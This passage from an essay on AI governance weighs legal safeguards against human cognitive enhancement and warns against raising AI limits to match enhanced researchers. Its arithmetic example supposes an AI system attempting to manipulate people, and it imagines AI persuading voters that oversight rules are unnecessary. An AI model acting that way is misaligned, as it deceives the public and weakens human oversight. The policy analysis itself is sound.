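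In *Being Against Handoverism*, TheZvi argues that the only acceptable plan that doesn't end with AI in charge is not to build superintelligence at all. If the first limit rises whenever companies can show adequate safeguards, it may only delay the situation that Altman and Brockman want to avoid. The delay would still be valuable if people used it to learn how to check more capable systems.

### Whether the approaches help each other

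Whether safeguards and enhancement complement each other depends on the safeguard. A law that blocks manipulation, for example, makes enhancement less valuable. Suppose an AI system makes 100 attempts to manipulate people, who see through 30 of them. An enhancement that improved their judgement by a fifth would let them see through 36, a gain of 6. If a law first stopped 60 of the attempts, people would see through 12 of the other 40 without the enhancement and about 14 with it, a gain of only about 2. The enhancement would still be useful in case the law lapsed.

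Safeguards that inform people are more useful the better those people reason. For example, a list of what a councillor's brief leaves out helps him only if he can see why a missing survey matters.

Safeguards also need capable people to keep them in force. The legislators who write a law retire, and their successors may weaken it. Two years after passing the AI Act, EU lawmakers had softened its duty to make staff AI-literate and postponed its rules on human oversight. Voters can resist such changes, but AI systems may be telling them why the rules are unnecessary. According to the Stimson Center, American voters don't punish politicians for anti-democratic acts, even ones they oppose.

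The more durable legal safeguards include constitutional protections like Chile's, which are hard to repeal, and rights for injured users to sue, like California's, which still work when a regulator loses interest. But even these depend on judges and citizens who can recognise a loss of control. Making pupils practise reasoning without AI at school would do more to develop that ability than any enhancement now on sale.

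Enhancement needs safeguards at least as much. Without them, employers could demand that staff take stimulants, and the maker of a brain implant could change how it interprets its users' thoughts. Enhancement could also give some people a claim to rule over others. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* warns that if scientists could identify people who were biologically more moral, those people would seem entitled to more say in political decisions. Even a bogus science of enhancement could lead to arbitrary inequalities of power or help authoritarian rulers. The warning applies to intelligence too, and companies already make exaggerated claims about which embryos will be clever.

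Those who doubt that the approaches are complementary can argue that they compete for limited time and political attention. The Stimson Center observes that oversight usually follows a catastrophe, whereas the loss of judgement and accountability is likely to be gradual, like the build-up of hidden risk before the 2008 financial crisis. Politicians who rarely think about a slow problem may welcome the idea that technology will solve it. If they expect everyone to merge with AI in ten years, a difficult law about chatbots can seem pointless. AI companies also have a commercial reason to prefer remedies that don't restrict their products.

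Enhancement competes with safeguards more for attention than for money. The investors in Merge Labs would not otherwise have funded a regulator, and neuroscientists would not otherwise be drafting laws. Some of the research could still do harm if AI developers were the first to exploit it, as Yudkowsky and Soares warn in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The two approaches compete most directly in the proposal to loosen the limits on AI as human capabilities grow, because Altman and Brockman don't specify whose capabilities count. If a few hundred enhanced researchers could understand a more powerful system, companies might argue that the limit should rise. Everyone else would then face an AI system further ahead of them and be no better able to judge what it told them. It would be safer to tie the limit to what unenhanced people can check, using tools and advisers that don't come from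 the company whose system is under review.
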